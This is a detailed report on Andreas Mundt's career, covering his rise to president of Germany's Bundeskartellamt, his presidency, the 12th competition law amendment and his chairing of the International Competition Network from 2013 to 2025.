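# The career of Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt

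## From law student to head of policy at the Bundeskartellamt, 1960 to 2009

Andreas Mundt, born in Bonn on 13 August 1960, is a German lawyer who has led the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's national competition authority, since December 2009. He retires at the end of 2026. From 2013 to May 2025 he also chaired the steering group of the International Competition Network (ICN), a voluntary association of competition authorities.

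D'Kart's *Adventskalender 2026* (2026), from a competition law blog at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, credits Mundt with shaping German competition policy for almost two decades as nobody else did. It is a farewell from friends, so its praise needs some discounting. It also describes an oddity of the office, and that description does not depend on liking him. The president alone heads the agency but cannot instruct the independent units inside it that decide cases. A president who wants influence has to find it abroad, in the media or by putting forward ideas. Most of Mundt's earlier jobs were closer to that kind of work than to deciding cases. According to the published dates, he spent less than two years as a case handler before he moved to international relations and policy.

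### The Bundeskartellamt and the law it enforces

The Bundeskartellamt (Federal Cartel Office) is an independent federal authority attached to the economics ministry. It has been based in Bonn since October 1999. According to its *Tasks & organisational structure*, the agency employs more than 400 people and had a budget of 35 million euros in 2023. It enforces the Act against Restraints of Competition, known by its German initials as the GWB, which came into force on 1 January 1958. Where a practice is likely to affect trade between European Union member states, the agency also applies the EU's competition rules, which are much the same in content.

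The oldest part of the Bundeskartellamt's work concerns cartels. The GWB prohibits agreements between companies that prevent, restrict or distort competition, and the most serious are secret deals on prices, quantities, sales territories or customers. The agency's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026), which explains its procedures to other authorities, shows how closely they resemble criminal prosecution. The agency asks a local court for a search warrant and hands it over during the search, because an earlier warning could ruin the investigation. Before imposing a fine, it sends the companies and individuals a written accusation, gives their lawyers full access to the file and hears their reply. Anyone who contests the fine can have the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court examine the facts of the case in full.

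Parliament added merger control to the GWB in 1973, with the law's second amendment. Companies above certain size thresholds must notify the agency of a planned takeover and may not complete it until the agency has cleared it. The agency has one month for an initial review, and the vast majority of deals go no further. If a deal raises problems that cannot be settled in that month, the agency opens an in-depth investigation, after which it can clear the merger, clear it on conditions or prohibit it. In Mundt's early years at the agency, the legal test was whether a merger would create or strengthen a dominant market position. The 2013 amendment changed the test to whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, as Mundt explained in *Focus, implementation, inclusiveness* (2013), an interview with the competition law journal Concurrences.

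The third task is controlling abuse of dominance. A dominant company faces little pressure from rivals, which gives it a great deal of freedom in how it treats suppliers, customers and competitors. The GWB allows companies to be dominant but forbids them to exploit this freedom in certain ways. The Bundeskartellamt describes this control as a regulatory tool that makes up for missing competition. Some of the prohibitions also apply to companies that are not dominant but have what the GWB calls relative or superior market power, for instance over a supplier. Abuse cases are often administrative proceedings, which can end in a finding that the conduct is illegal, without a fine.

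Besides these three duties, the agency houses the tribunals that review large federal procurement contracts, and it collects fuel prices from about 15,000 petrol stations so that drivers can compare them. It can also open inquiries into whole sectors of the economy.

Thirteen decision divisions now decide the cases. Nine cover particular sectors, two (the 10th and the 12th) only prosecute cartels, in any industry, one deals with consumer protection, and one took on the control of state energy price relief in 2023. Each division resembles a chamber of a court more than a department of a ministry. A panel of the chair and two associate members decides each case by majority, so the associates can outvote the chair. All three must be civil servants appointed for life and qualified to serve as judges or senior civil servants. The GWB bars them from owning or managing companies and from sitting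 on company boards. Neither the president nor the economics ministry can tell them how to decide.

A division's number does not reliably show which sectors it covered in the past. In September 2006, the Bundeskartellamt reduced the number of divisions handling merger and abuse cases from ten to nine and redistributed their sectors (Bundeskartellamt, 2006). The 8th Decision Division dealt with banks when Mundt worked there. Its sectors are now electricity, gas, hydrogen, district heating, water and coal mining, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *New head for the 8th Decision Division* (2025).

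### Law studies and the economics ministry

Mundt studied law in Bonn and in Lausanne, Switzerland. German lawyers take a first state examination at the end of their university course, then do practical training in courts, public authorities and law firms, and then take a second state examination, which qualifies them for judicial office. The second examination mattered later because it is the usual way to meet the GWB's requirement for members of a decision division.

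Competition Policy International's *Andreas Mundt*, an author entry at a specialist publisher, is the only source that dates Mundt's examinations, placing them in 1985 and 1990. It also lists Geneva as a third place of study. The Bundeskartellamt's own biography, in *President & Vice President*, lists only Bonn and Lausanne. This report follows the agency's version. Mundt may have spent a term in Geneva, but no other source records one. The published biographies do not record where he did his practical training or what else he may have done in the five years between the two examinations.

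In 1991 Mundt joined the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs, to which the Bundeskartellamt belongs. He became a desk officer in its task force for the "New German Länder", the states that had joined the Federal Republic from East Germany in October 1990. A desk officer (*Referent*) is a working-level official who handles a subject and writes papers on it for superiors. *Andreas Mundt*, a speaker profile from re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, gives the task force's German title as *Leitungsstab Neue Bundesländer*, which suggests a staff unit close to the ministry's leadership. Competition Policy International says that he worked on integrating the new states and acquired civil servant status there. The record does not show whether he dealt with privatisation, subsidies or something else.

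### Seven years on the staff of a parliamentary group

In 1993 Mundt joined the staff of the Free Democratic Party (FDP) group in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The FDP, a liberal party, was then in government with the Christian Democrats. Mundt was the group's desk officer for labour and social law until 2000. Parliamentary groups employ such specialists to analyse bills, draft motions and prepare deputies for committee meetings.

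re:publica, in the German version of its profile, describes the move as a secondment, which would mean that Mundt remained an official of the ministry on loan to the group. The English version has him simply joining the staff, and so does the speaker biography in the OECD's *Andreas Mundt*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The two accounts are compatible, but the German one is more precise about his legal position.

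The entry at Competition Policy International differs more. It dates the move to 1992 and says Mundt worked until 1999 for Gisela Babel, an FDP deputy who headed the group's working group on labour and social policy. It also calls him a "Speaker", which looks like a mistranslation of *Referent*. The Bundeskartellamt gives 1993 to 2000 and names no deputy. The OECD gives the same dates, and the International Bar Association's *Speaker details*, written for a conference in September 2026, also puts the move in 1993. The last two texts share whole phrases and probably go back to one original, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Still, a biography printed in 2010 already gave 1993, and of these sources the agency is the most likely to have had Mundt check its dates. The work for Babel is compatible with the agency's version, since a desk officer for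 social law would naturally have dealt with the deputy in charge of that field. The agency may just have left her out.

None of these biographies connects Mundt with a particular bill, so they don't show what he achieved in those seven years or what views he held on labour law. He spent that time inside the institution that makes and amends federal laws, including the GWB.

### From case handler to head of policy

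Mundt entered the Bundeskartellamt in 2000, at 39 or 40. Judging by their titles, none of his earlier posts was in competition law. He began as an associate member of a decision division, a position the agency calls "rapporteur" in English and re:publica calls *Beisitzer* in German. A rapporteur prepares a case for the panel of three. In a merger case this means questioning the companies, their competitors, suppliers and customers, working out from the answers how the market functions, and proposing a decision. The rapporteur then votes on it with the chair and the other associate. Neither of Mundt's next two posts at the agency came with a vote on individual cases, and the presidency has none.

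The agency's biography mentions his work on banks in the 8th Decision Division. The re:publica biography adds that this division was responsible for credit institutions and lotteries, and that Mundt also worked on card payment systems in the 4th. The biographies don't name any cases from this period or explain how he divided his time between the two divisions. There is very little record of Mundt's own role in deciding cases, and a panel would have made any decisions he took part in.

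In 2001 he became head of the International Unit. That year a small group of competition authorities founded the ICN, largely because companies increasingly had to notify the same merger in many countries, each with its own rules and deadlines. The US Department of Justice's *International Competition Network Conference Promotes Convergence Among World's Antitrust Enforcers* (2005) puts the number of founding agencies at 13. In the interview with Concurrences, Mundt remembered "little more than a dozen of us". In *The ICN at Twenty*, Mundt (2021) called the founding a formative experience for everyone involved and added that things had not gone smoothly. A May 2025 notice in the Bundeskartellamt's *Current contents of the Federal Cartel Office* confirms that he took part, but his exact contribution is harder to establish, as he was a new head of unit and Ulf Böge was president of the agency.

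The ICN's steering group unanimously elected Böge chair on 23 September 2004, making him the first chair from the Bundeskartellamt. The network then had 84 member authorities from 75 countries (Bundeskartellamt, 2004). The agency's *Review of 2004 / Prospects for 2005*, published that December, lists cooperation with other authorities among its key activities of the previous five years. Mundt ran the International Unit for most of that period, so he could see up close what chairing the network involved, nine years before he became chair himself.

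In June 2005 the agency held the ICN's annual conference in Bonn. More than 400 people came from 80 competition agencies and from international organisations, businesses, law firms and universities. The US Department of Justice called it the largest gathering of competition officials ever. The Bundeskartellamt's 2025 notice lists Mundt as the host, which is generous, since Böge was both president of the agency and chair of the network. Mundt may well have organised much of the event, but it is unclear from the biographies which post he held that June, because he changed jobs again in 2005.

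The new job was head of the General Policy Division, the *Grundsatzabteilung*. As the Bundeskartellamt describes it today, the division advises the decision divisions on difficult legal and economic questions, but they need not follow its advice, and it decides no cases itself. It also represents the agency in the decision-making bodies of the European Union, takes part in reforms of German and European competition law, coordinates cooperation with foreign authorities, handles the press and assists the president. Some details were probably different in 2005, and digital questions presumably took up less of its time. If its main tasks were the same, Mundt spent four years preparing, for two successive presidents, most of what the agency's president does in public: arguing for changes in the law, dealing with Brussels and foreign colleagues, and explaining decisions to journalists.

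*Das Medienkartellrecht ist hinreichend flexibel* (2010), an interview with Mundt in the media management journal MedienWirtschaft soon after he took office, noted that the division had a reputation as the heart of the agency. Later careers support this to some extent. Konrad Ost, who had joined the Bundeskartellamt in the same year as Mundt, took over the division in 2010 and became vice president in 2015.

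It is unclear how much of the agency's policy between 2005 and 2009 was Mundt's own, because a head of division works in the president's name and the papers he drafts rarely carry his own name. For example, the decision divisions were reorganised in 2006, while Mundt was head of policy, but the announcement does not identify who devised the change.

Mundt, then 49, succeeded Bernhard Heitzer as president at the end of 2009. The agency dates the change to December 2009, while the journal *MedienWirtschaft* dates it to early 2010. The journal also cited the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national daily, which had described the new president as very well versed in his subject, articulate and "not without Rhenish wit". Mundt told another newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, on taking office that the agency must not be afraid of big names.

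## The presidency since 2009 and the limits of its power

### An appointment under an FDP minister

Mundt became president a few weeks after the Christian Democrats and the FDP formed a new coalition government in October 2009, with Rainer Brüderle of the FDP as economics minister. Heitzer left the Bundeskartellamt to join Brüderle's ministry as a state secretary, the rank just below minister. A minister normally chooses the head of an agency attached to the ministry, so Brüderle very probably proposed Mundt, although the Bundeskartellamt's biography of him does not name who did.

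An FDP minister was in charge when Mundt, a former member of the FDP group's staff, got the job. It is unclear whether anyone objected at the time. Mundt was an obvious internal candidate in any case, having spent nine years at the agency, four of them as head of policy. He later served under Social Democratic, Christian Democratic and Green ministers, but this is weak evidence that they all wanted him, because the presidency had no fixed term that a minister could have let expire.

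### What the president controls

The federal government's bill for the 12th GWB amendment, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), describes the president as responsible for steering the agency, setting its strategy and representing it in public. The same passage also attributes official decisions on competition to the agency's leadership, which is misleading because the decision divisions take them.

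The president is left with organisation, publicity, advice on legislation and work abroad. Staffing is probably the president's strongest means of influence within the office, since the choice of a division's head affects how it works for years. The Bundeskartellamt's *Changes in heads of decision divisions* (2025) announced, for example, that Christian Ewald would take over the 5th Decision Division and keep running the 8th for the time being.

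Mundt's other means of influence depend on persuasion, and much of his job is explaining to an impatient public what the agency cannot do. In June 2026, as a temporary government rebate on fuel was running out, he told the news broadcaster ntv what drivers could expect. He said the agency could not lower prices at the push of a button, a remark that became the headline of ntv's *Bundeskartellamt* (2026). He promised to watch prices closely, and explained why investigations take time and where the agency's powers end.

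### Cartel fines

Cartel fines are hard to credit to a president. They peaked at more than 1 billion euros in 2014, when the agency concluded cases against sugar producers (about 280 million), brewers (338 million) and sausage makers (338 million). In 2019 they totalled about 848 million euros, including 646 million imposed on three steel companies. In 2024 they totalled about 26 million.

One large case can dominate a year, so the drop does not by itself show that the agency became less strict. How cartels come to light also matters. A cartel member that reports the others can escape a fine, and many of the big cases began that way. Such reports became much rarer after the mid-2010s. A common explanation is that a company that confesses still faces damages claims from its customers.

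The sausage case also showed that the agency could not always collect the fines it imposed. Two of the companies, which together owed 128 million euros, escaped payment because their group dissolved them and moved their business elsewhere. The agency could not close this loophole itself, but Parliament did so in 2017 with the 9th amendment.

The 12th amendment would give the agency a way to look for cartels without waiting for a confession. Under a new Section 32h, it could search the bids in large public tenders for suspicious patterns, without any prior suspicion, and keep the data for up to five years. The German government cites research that collusion among bidders raises prices by 15 to 20 per cent, and points to Spain and Denmark, which already screen tenders this way. Mundt welcomed the proposal. If the screening works, fines could rise again, though probably only after several years,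 because a suspicious pattern is only the start of an investigation.

### Fuel prices and food retail

Politicians expect the agency to act quickly on fuel more often than on any other subject. Since 1 April 2026, a separate law has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. Parliament also tightened the control of abuse in the fuel sector by adding Section 29a to the GWB. The new rules include a reversed burden of proof, which Mundt discussed with ntv. Such a rule generally requires a company to justify conduct that the agency would otherwise have to prove abusive. This makes a case easier to win, but the agency still has to investigate and give the company a hearing.

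The agency knows much more about prices at the pump than about the trade between refineries, wholesalers and stations. The 12th amendment would let its fuel price unit order wholesale suppliers, without needing to suspect wrongdoing, to report their customers, quantities, prices and sales regions at regular intervals for up to six months at a time. The federal government expects this to affect at most ten suppliers. The proposal stems from a decision by the governing parties in April 2026, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz gave the fuel provisions as the reason for treating the whole bill as urgent.

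The agency has had difficulty stopping mergers in food retail. In 2015 it prohibited the supermarket group Edeka from taking over its smaller competitor Kaiser's Tengelmann. The GWB, however, allows the economics minister to authorise a prohibited merger if benefits to the whole economy or an overriding public interest outweigh the harm to competition. Sigmar Gabriel, the Social Democratic economics minister, used this power in 2016. The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court suspended the authorisation, but the merger went ahead after Edeka's rival Rewe agreed to take some of the stores and dropped its challenge.

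A year later, the 9th amendment made it harder for competitors to challenge a minister's authorisation in court. The German government now thinks this went too far and wants to reverse it.

The outcome still matters to suppliers. The *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf 12. GWB Novelle* (2026) of the Markenverband, the association of brand manufacturers, cites a November 2025 finding by the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition. The commission concluded that concentration in food retail had caused massive problems for competition, especially since the Edeka merger. The association also doubts that the Bundeskartellamt is as worried about concentration as it repeatedly claims, and complains that one of the agency's examinations has still produced no result. The complaint about delay may be fair, but the agency did try to stop the Edeka merger.

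### The dispute over merger thresholds

In his last year in office, Mundt publicly opposed part of the government's reform. The 12th amendment would raise all three main turnover thresholds for notifying a merger.

| Turnover | Current threshold | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All companies together, worldwide | €500 million | €750 million |
| One company, in Germany | €50 million | €75 million |
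| Another company, in Germany | €17.5 million | €20 million |

An alternative test, the transaction value threshold, is based on the price of the deal and matters mostly for digital and pharmaceutical companies.

The German government argues that inflation and growth push more and more companies over a fixed threshold, so the agency has to examine mergers of little importance to the economy. It expects 147 fewer initial reviews and one fewer in-depth investigation a year. An initial review takes a company about 60 hours of work and costs it about 15,000 euros in legal advice. Together, the changes to merger control would save businesses about 2.8 million euros a year, which is not much for an economy the size of Germany's. The stronger argument is that the agency's staff could spend the time saved on more serious cases.

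In Brussels on 17 June 2026, Mundt warned of "under-enforcement". According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, he said that many companies were holding back deals that would raise concerns today, often in local or regional markets: "We know companies that are only waiting for those thresholds to be raised". He added that the authorities had no effective way to repair a market after a harmful merger.

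The government accepts part of this argument. It raised the lowest threshold by only 14 per cent because a larger increase could have let harmful regional mergers escape review. Some regional mergers would still escape review, however. If a regional company with a turnover of 600 million euros buys a local competitor with 30 million, all of it earned in Germany, the companies have to notify the merger today. Under the new rules they would not have to, regardless of the lowest threshold, because their combined turnover is below 750 million.

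Mundt's warning is therefore plausible, but it does not establish how many harmful deals would escape review. He did not name the companies he had in mind, at least in the published account. As head of the agency, he also has an interest in keeping its reach wide, although he would not be there to use it. The Federal Bar (BRAK, 2026), by contrast, welcomed the higher thresholds as relief for companies and the agency. The industry federation BDI called the increase too modest in its *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*.

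Mundt had changed his own position shortly before. He had long opposed letting the agency call in mergers below the thresholds, according to Chambers' *Phase zero what will change under the German competition law reform*, but in January 2026 he publicly asked for this power, as osna.fm's *Antitrust Chief Calls for Expanded Powers to Combat Price Fixing* reported. In Brussels, however, he said that the agency had not requested a combination of fewer notifications and a power to call in deals. He most likely wanted the new power in addition to the existing thresholds, not in exchange for higher ones.

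It could, for example, be applied to private-equity roll-ups, in which an investor buys many companies in the same trade, each too small for its purchase to need approval. *Inside Mundt's mission to keep Germany on top of competition challenges* (Crofts, 2026), an interview published in August, lists these among the subjects on Mundt's mind, along with online pricing and AI.

### Section 32f and the case against the agency

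Mundt's remark that there was no good way to repair a damaged market is surprising, because parliament had given the agency a tool to do this three years earlier. Section 32f, part of the 11th amendment of 2023, lets the agency intervene in a market where competition does not work, even if no company has broken the law. In *Done! German antitrust authority gets far reaching new powers*, Sven Giegold, who had launched the reform as a state secretary in the economics ministry, called it the most fundamental since Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister under whom the GWB came into force.

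The procedure starts with a sector inquiry, which by law the agency should complete within 18 months. After publishing its report, the agency has two main options. It can require particular companies to notify future mergers even below the usual thresholds. Or, if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, it can order remedies, such as making companies give competitors access to something they need. As a last resort, it can break up a company. Before ordering remedies, it must hold an oral hearing, a format so cumbersome that the agency had not used it for 20 years. The 12th amendment would replace it with a more flexible public hearing.

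In *The Bundeskartellamt must finally make use of its new powers to intervene*, an article for the campaign group Rebalance Now, Bank (2026) calls the results disappointing. He counts six sector inquiries completed since the reform, only two of which led to any further step under Section 32f.

After an inquiry into household waste and waste glass, the agency began examining whether the Rethmann group, which owns the waste company Remondis, should have to notify smaller takeovers. In the other case, which concerns refineries and wholesale fuel, the agency opened proceedings in March 2025, mainly to find out how published price quotations affect competition. Bank contrasts this record with Britain, where the authorities made the airport operator BAA sell several airports and ordered the sale of a cement plant. He would like the agency to look at food retail, where four groups hold more than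 87 per cent of the market and the last sector inquiry is twelve years old.

The count is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the agency lacked the will to act, since the agency tried to use Section 32f in the fuel case. The provision was also less than three years old when Bank wrote, while Britain's system had been in force for almost six years when the authorities ordered the airport sales in 2009. The sector divisions also conduct the inquiries, so Mundt could encourage them to use the new power but could not order a remedy himself.

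To investigate the fuel trade, the agency ordered companies to hand over information. Companies challenged these orders in July 2025, and Bank notes that by March 2026 the agency could continue the proceedings only to a very limited extent. The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court has since ruled in two cases on whether the agency may use its investigative powers under Section 32f at all. The Bundesregierung does not state the result in its bill, but its reaction suggests that the agency lost. The government insists that the power follows directly from the wording of the GWB and that the agency needs only an initial suspicion of a significant and continuing disruption of competition.

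If the court's view prevails, it would weaken the agency's powers well beyond the fuel market. Section 32f is meant for markets in which nobody has broken the law, and the agency can hardly design a remedy for such a market if companies need not answer its questions. The government decided against clarifying Section 32f and proposes clearer wording only for the separate fuel price unit, so the agency will have to persuade the courts. The bill would help a little by allowing appeals from the Düsseldorf court to the Federal Court of Justice without special permission, a change that Mundt supported.

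### Retirement and an eight-year term

Mundt's last day should be 31 December 2026. The retirement age for federal civil servants rises in steps to 67 for those born in 1964 or later. For those born in 1960, it is 66 years and four months, which Mundt reaches on 13 December. Officials leave at the end of the month in which they reach the age limit.

Section 51a of the draft 12th amendment would limit future presidents to a single term of eight years. If this rule had applied to Mundt, his presidency would have ended in December 2017. He would have been in office for the record fines of 2014 but not for those of 2019, and he would have left before parliament created Section 19a, the rule on large digital companies, or Section 32f. The draft suspends a permanent official's previous post during the presidency, so he could probably have returned to his and stayed in public service.

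The German government points out that Germany is the only EU country that appoints the head of its competition authority without a time limit. German regulators such as the Federal Network Agency already have fixed terms for their heads. The government also says that a fixed term allows regular reviews of the president's performance, but this argument is less convincing because a president who cannot be reappointed has nothing to gain from a good review. Independence is a better argument for a single term, since the president would have no reason to please the minister in the hope of a second. However, a single term would also limit the president's experience. Mundt's influence depended partly on contacts and a reputation that he built over many years, and a successor would have about half as long to do so.

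It is unclear whether the amendment has become law. The government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 14 August 2026, and the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung legt Reform des Kartellrechts vor* (2026) announced it to parliament on 8 September. The last documented step is a hearing on 14 October, where the experts disagreed about the reform, according to *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Jeglinski, 2026).

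The succession was also open at the end of November. In its farewell of 30 November, D'Kart thanked Mundt for his tough work for competition and for "wonderful entertainment", and dedicated its Advent calendar to him, with 24 quiz questions about the agency's presidents. It promised to reveal everything there was to say about his successor before Christmas, but did not give a name. A president appointed before the amendment takes effect might still avoid the eight-year limit.

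## Chairing the International Competition Network, 2013 to 2025

Mundt chaired the ICN's steering group for almost twelve years and gave up the post in May 2025, nineteen months before his retirement. It gave him even less formal power than the presidency of the Bundeskartellamt, because nobody in the ICN can give orders to a member authority.

### How the ICN works

The founders wanted a network that could not give its members orders. During the 1990s, officials had debated a global competition law, an international antitrust authority and competition rules under the World Trade Organization, but none of these plans succeeded. In 2000 an American advisory committee proposed a looser forum where authorities, companies and outside experts could consult one another, and the ICN followed in 2001. Mundt recalls that its working title was "Global Competition Network". After the riots at that year's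 G8 summit, the Italian authority feared that the word "global" would draw protesters to the first conference in Naples, so the founders hastily changed the name in a conference call.

The network has no headquarters and no permanent staff. Member authorities lend officials, and one authority oversees the secretariat with help from others. Lawyers, economists, academics and business representatives take part as unpaid advisers. Under the ICN's *Operational Framework* (2025), the network makes no binding rules, and members decide whether and how to follow its recommendations.

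Most of the work takes place in five working groups. According to the European Commission's *International Competition Network (ICN)*, they deal with advocacy, agency effectiveness, cartels, mergers and unilateral conduct, which is roughly what German law calls abuse of dominance. A group usually starts by asking members about their experience and comparing the answers in a report. In later years it may write a handbook of practical advice. Once there is enough agreement, it may draw up recommended practices, as the ICN's *Guide for New Co-Chairs* (2018) explains. These are the network's highest form of guidance. The steering group reaches consensus when almost all members support a proposal or abstain.

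Germany's merger rules show how such a recommendation can work. Companies once had to notify the Bundeskartellamt of some mergers even if only one of them did significant business in Germany. The ICN recommended that authorities review only mergers with a real link to their own country. Parliament then added a second domestic turnover threshold, the lowest of the three that the government now wants to raise. Mundt said in the interview with Concurrences that the ICN's recommendations were one of the factors behind this change. By March 2006, 33 member jurisdictions had brought their merger rules closer to the recommendations, although some might have done so anyway.

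### Election and tenure

The steering group now has up to 21 members, usually heads of authorities, who serve for one year at a time. It sets the network's priorities, creates and dissolves working groups, approves their work and admits new members. The group chooses a chair from its members in odd-numbered years for a two-year term. The chair prepares and leads its meetings, represents the ICN in public and can nominate vice chairs and project leaders, whom the group must approve.

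The steering group elected Mundt chair on 3 September 2013, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Andreas Mundt becomes the new Chair of the International Competition Network* (2013). He succeeded Eduardo Pérez Motta, head of the Mexican competition authority, who had been chair since April 2012. The vice chairs were Bruno Lasserre of France and Vinicius Marques de Carvalho of Brazil. Mundt's three priorities were focus, inclusiveness and implementation, the last meaning that authorities should use the ICN's papers in their daily work. These partly continued the priorities of Pérez Motta, whose *Chair's Report* (2013) had listed member engagement, assistance to members and the visibility of competition policy.

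In May 2017 the steering group elected Mundt to a third term (Bundeskartellamt, 2017), and it re-elected him in 2019 and October 2021. The 2021 term was meant to last only until 2022, but he was still chair at the Barcelona conference in October 2023. He passed the chair to Andrea Marván, president of the Mexican authority, at the annual conference in Edinburgh from 7 to 9 May 2025 (ICN, 2025). He stayed on the steering group.

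On the last day of that conference, the members adopted rules that limit a chair to two terms. Under this limit, Mundt would have had to leave in 2017. The rules favour sharing leadership among more members, but there is no evidence that the members meant them as a criticism of him. Marvan (2025), in *Chair Andrea Marvan's Vision for the ICN*, called the network mature and successful, with room still for growth.

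The ICN grew only modestly under Mundt, from 126 member authorities when he took over to 135 in 2017, 139 in 2019 and slightly more than 140 when he left. Most of its growth had come in the twelve years before his election, and by 2013 few authorities were left to recruit, the most important being China's.

### The framework on fair procedures

Mundt counts the 2019 ICN Framework on Competition Agency Procedures (CAP) among the five milestones in the network's history. It concerns how authorities treat the companies they investigate. The idea came from Makan Delrahim, then head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who proposed a separate international agreement on due process in June 2018. His staff discussed a draft with more than 40 authorities that autumn.

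All of them supported the principles, but several wanted to put the agreement under the ICN to use its existing structures. Alford (2019), a senior official in Delrahim's division, said in a speech that the Americans accepted the suggestion and worked "closely and tirelessly" with Mundt and his staff to turn the US draft into an ICN document. Mundt remembers that the debate was at times controversial and centred on whether the framework should stand alone. The steering group wanted to avoid a patchwork of rival agreements and approved the framework unanimously on 3 April 2019, according to the Department of Justice's *New Multilateral Framework on Procedures Approved by the International Competition Network* (2019).

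An authority that joins declares that it intends in good faith to follow the principles as far as its own laws allow. It should:

- treat foreign companies no worse than domestic ones in the same situation
- publish its procedural rules and protect confidential information
- tell companies as soon as practical that it is investigating them, and on what legal basis
- give them the evidence they need for their defence and a chance to respond
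- keep officials with conflicts of interest away from cases
- give written reasons for its final decisions
- impose no penalty in a contested case unless the company can turn to an independent court or tribunal.

Within six months, the authority also has to fill in a template explaining how its procedures meet these principles. Any participant can ask another for a confidential discussion of a procedural problem, but companies have no right to demand one. The authority that receives the request decides alone whether to change anything. An authority whose national law conflicts with one of the principles can declare an exception.

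In *ICN's Framework for Competition Agency Procedures, Part 1*, O'Brien (2019), a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, thought these tools were the real novelty. O'Brien pointed out that ICN members do not normally have to say whether they accept a recommendation. Under the framework, each authority has to sign up by name, which makes it easier for others to hold it to its commitments.

More than 60 authorities took part when the framework began in May 2019. In a progress report, the ICN (2021) counted 73 participants and about 65 completed templates, none of which listed an exception. There is much less evidence that authorities changed their behaviour. Costa Rica's authority considered the principles when drafting a by-law, and Iceland's used its template as the basis for a new website. The framework's three co-chairs, including the Bundeskartellamt, wrote the report and had an interest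 in presenting the framework as a success. The ICN does not vouch for the accuracy of the templates, which the authorities fill in themselves.

Some observers had doubts from the start. Competition Policy International's *US ICN approves multilateral framework on enforcement* reported that analysts thought the framework's effect could be limited, depending on how China responded. A week before the launch, Alford invited the Chinese authority to sign. In *ICN Due Process Initiatives over the Decades*, a 2021 essay on the ICN's website, Rill and Seidl credited the network with major accomplishments but found that due process was still not universal. They called for more accountability under the framework.

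### Digital markets

Mundt traces the ICN's interest in the digital economy to its 2015 conference in Sydney, where members discussed hotel booking platforms, among other subjects. In 2021 the steering group made Rod Sims, head of the Australian authority, vice chair for digital coordination. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, later became a vice chair focusing on digital issues, according to PYMNTS's *The ICN Steering Group Has Confirmed Lina Khan, Chair Of The US*.

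The members' experience with cases against dominant companies in digital markets was uneven. The working group on unilateral conduct asked 100 authorities about the cases they had brought between January 2016 and November 2021. Of the 47 that answered, 19 had brought 41 cases between them and 28 had brought none (ICN, 2023). Authorities without cases may have been less likely to reply, so the share with experience was probably lower across the whole network.

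Of the 41 cases, 29 concerned familiar kinds of abuse, such as refusing to deal with a competitor. Only 11 concerned newer ones, such as self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own services over those of its rivals. The authorities reported difficulty proving harm with traditional theories and designing remedies for fast-changing markets. There was no consensus among respondents on how to handle such cases, though most wanted more guidance. The follow-up, the ICN's *Theories of harm and Remedies Concerning UC in Digital Markets* (2025), again compared members' answers and offered lessons mainly for less experienced authorities. The ICN's work on abuse by digital companies had therefore not gone far beyond the first stage towards recommended practices.

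Members got further on data protection. In February 2020 the steering group started a project on competition, consumer protection and privacy, which led to the ICN handbook *Competition law enforcement at the intersection between competition and privacy* (2024). It records a consensus that a company with market power can exploit its users by collecting too much of their data, much as it could by overcharging them. The Bundeskartellamt's case against Facebook is one of the handbook's main examples, alongside cases from India, Italy and the European Commission.

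The handbook is a list of questions for authorities to work through. Officials first have to ask whether a case involves privacy at all. A secret agreement among bidders usually doesn't, for example, and a landlord who hides a recording device in a tenant's flat is not a matter for a competition authority. If competition and privacy concerns overlap, stronger competition may also improve privacy, because companies have to compete for users who care about it. But the two aims can conflict, for instance when a remedy would make a company share personal data with its rivals. For such conflicts, the handbook offers some principles and advice on working with data protection authorities, but no general solution.

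### What Mundt could achieve as chair

Mundt did not write any of these documents alone, and other authorities did much of the work. The principles on procedures came from the American draft. Japan's authority prepared the digital survey, with support from the European Commission and the French authority. Mundt's contribution is clearest in the negotiations that brought the American project into the ICN. Alford's account of that joint work was diplomatic, but it is probably more than a courtesy, because his side had first proposed a separate agreement.

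His influence on the ICN's digital work is harder to judge. *Entering the ICN's Third Decade* (Mundt, 2021) lists digitalisation among its five priorities for the network, and a chair can keep a subject on the agenda for years. However, many authorities were already dealing with large digital companies at home, so the ICN would very likely have taken up the subject under another chair too.

The main objection to the ICN is that it will not change much because it cannot bind its members. Mundt accepts that voluntary implementation limits its impact, but he argues that members who had to comply would agree only on the lowest common denominator, and that a voluntary network can recommend standards that some of its members do not yet meet.

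The German merger threshold supports Mundt's argument, because Germany fell short of the recommendation and later changed its law. The framework on procedures supports it less well. Alford stressed that the framework's principles were "not aspirational" and that most authorities already recognised them. Signing requires little change from authorities that already follow the rules and carries no penalty for those that do not. Mundt asked whether an opt-in framework could change systems that "face many more fundamental challenges", though he saw no reason to give up.

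In a 2015 survey, more than half of the authorities that responded had used the ICN's guidance to develop or revise their own procedures, guidelines or practices. But the network can do little for an authority whose own government turns against it. Mundt and Sarah Cardell, head of the British authority, warned in the network's last annual statement under his chairmanship (ICN, 2025) that economic and political pressure was increasing worldwide. In response, they could offer only an exchange of ideas and joint discussion of solutions.

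### The OECD, Berlin and a French farewell

Mundt has also sat on the bureau of the OECD's Competition Committee since 2010, according to the International Bar Association. The bureau is a small group of officials that helps steer the committee's work. The OECD and the ICN work on many of the same issues, and Mundt was in a position to help them avoid duplicating each other's work. In 2012 the organizations began a joint survey on cooperation between authorities. Respondents generally saw the OECD as the better place to prepare a legal framework, such as a model agreement on exchanging information. The two bodies also built on each other's work on fair procedures. The ICN had issued recommendations for merger reviews in the early 2000s, the OECD held discussions on the subject from 2010 to 2012, and the ICN then began a project covering all areas of enforcement.

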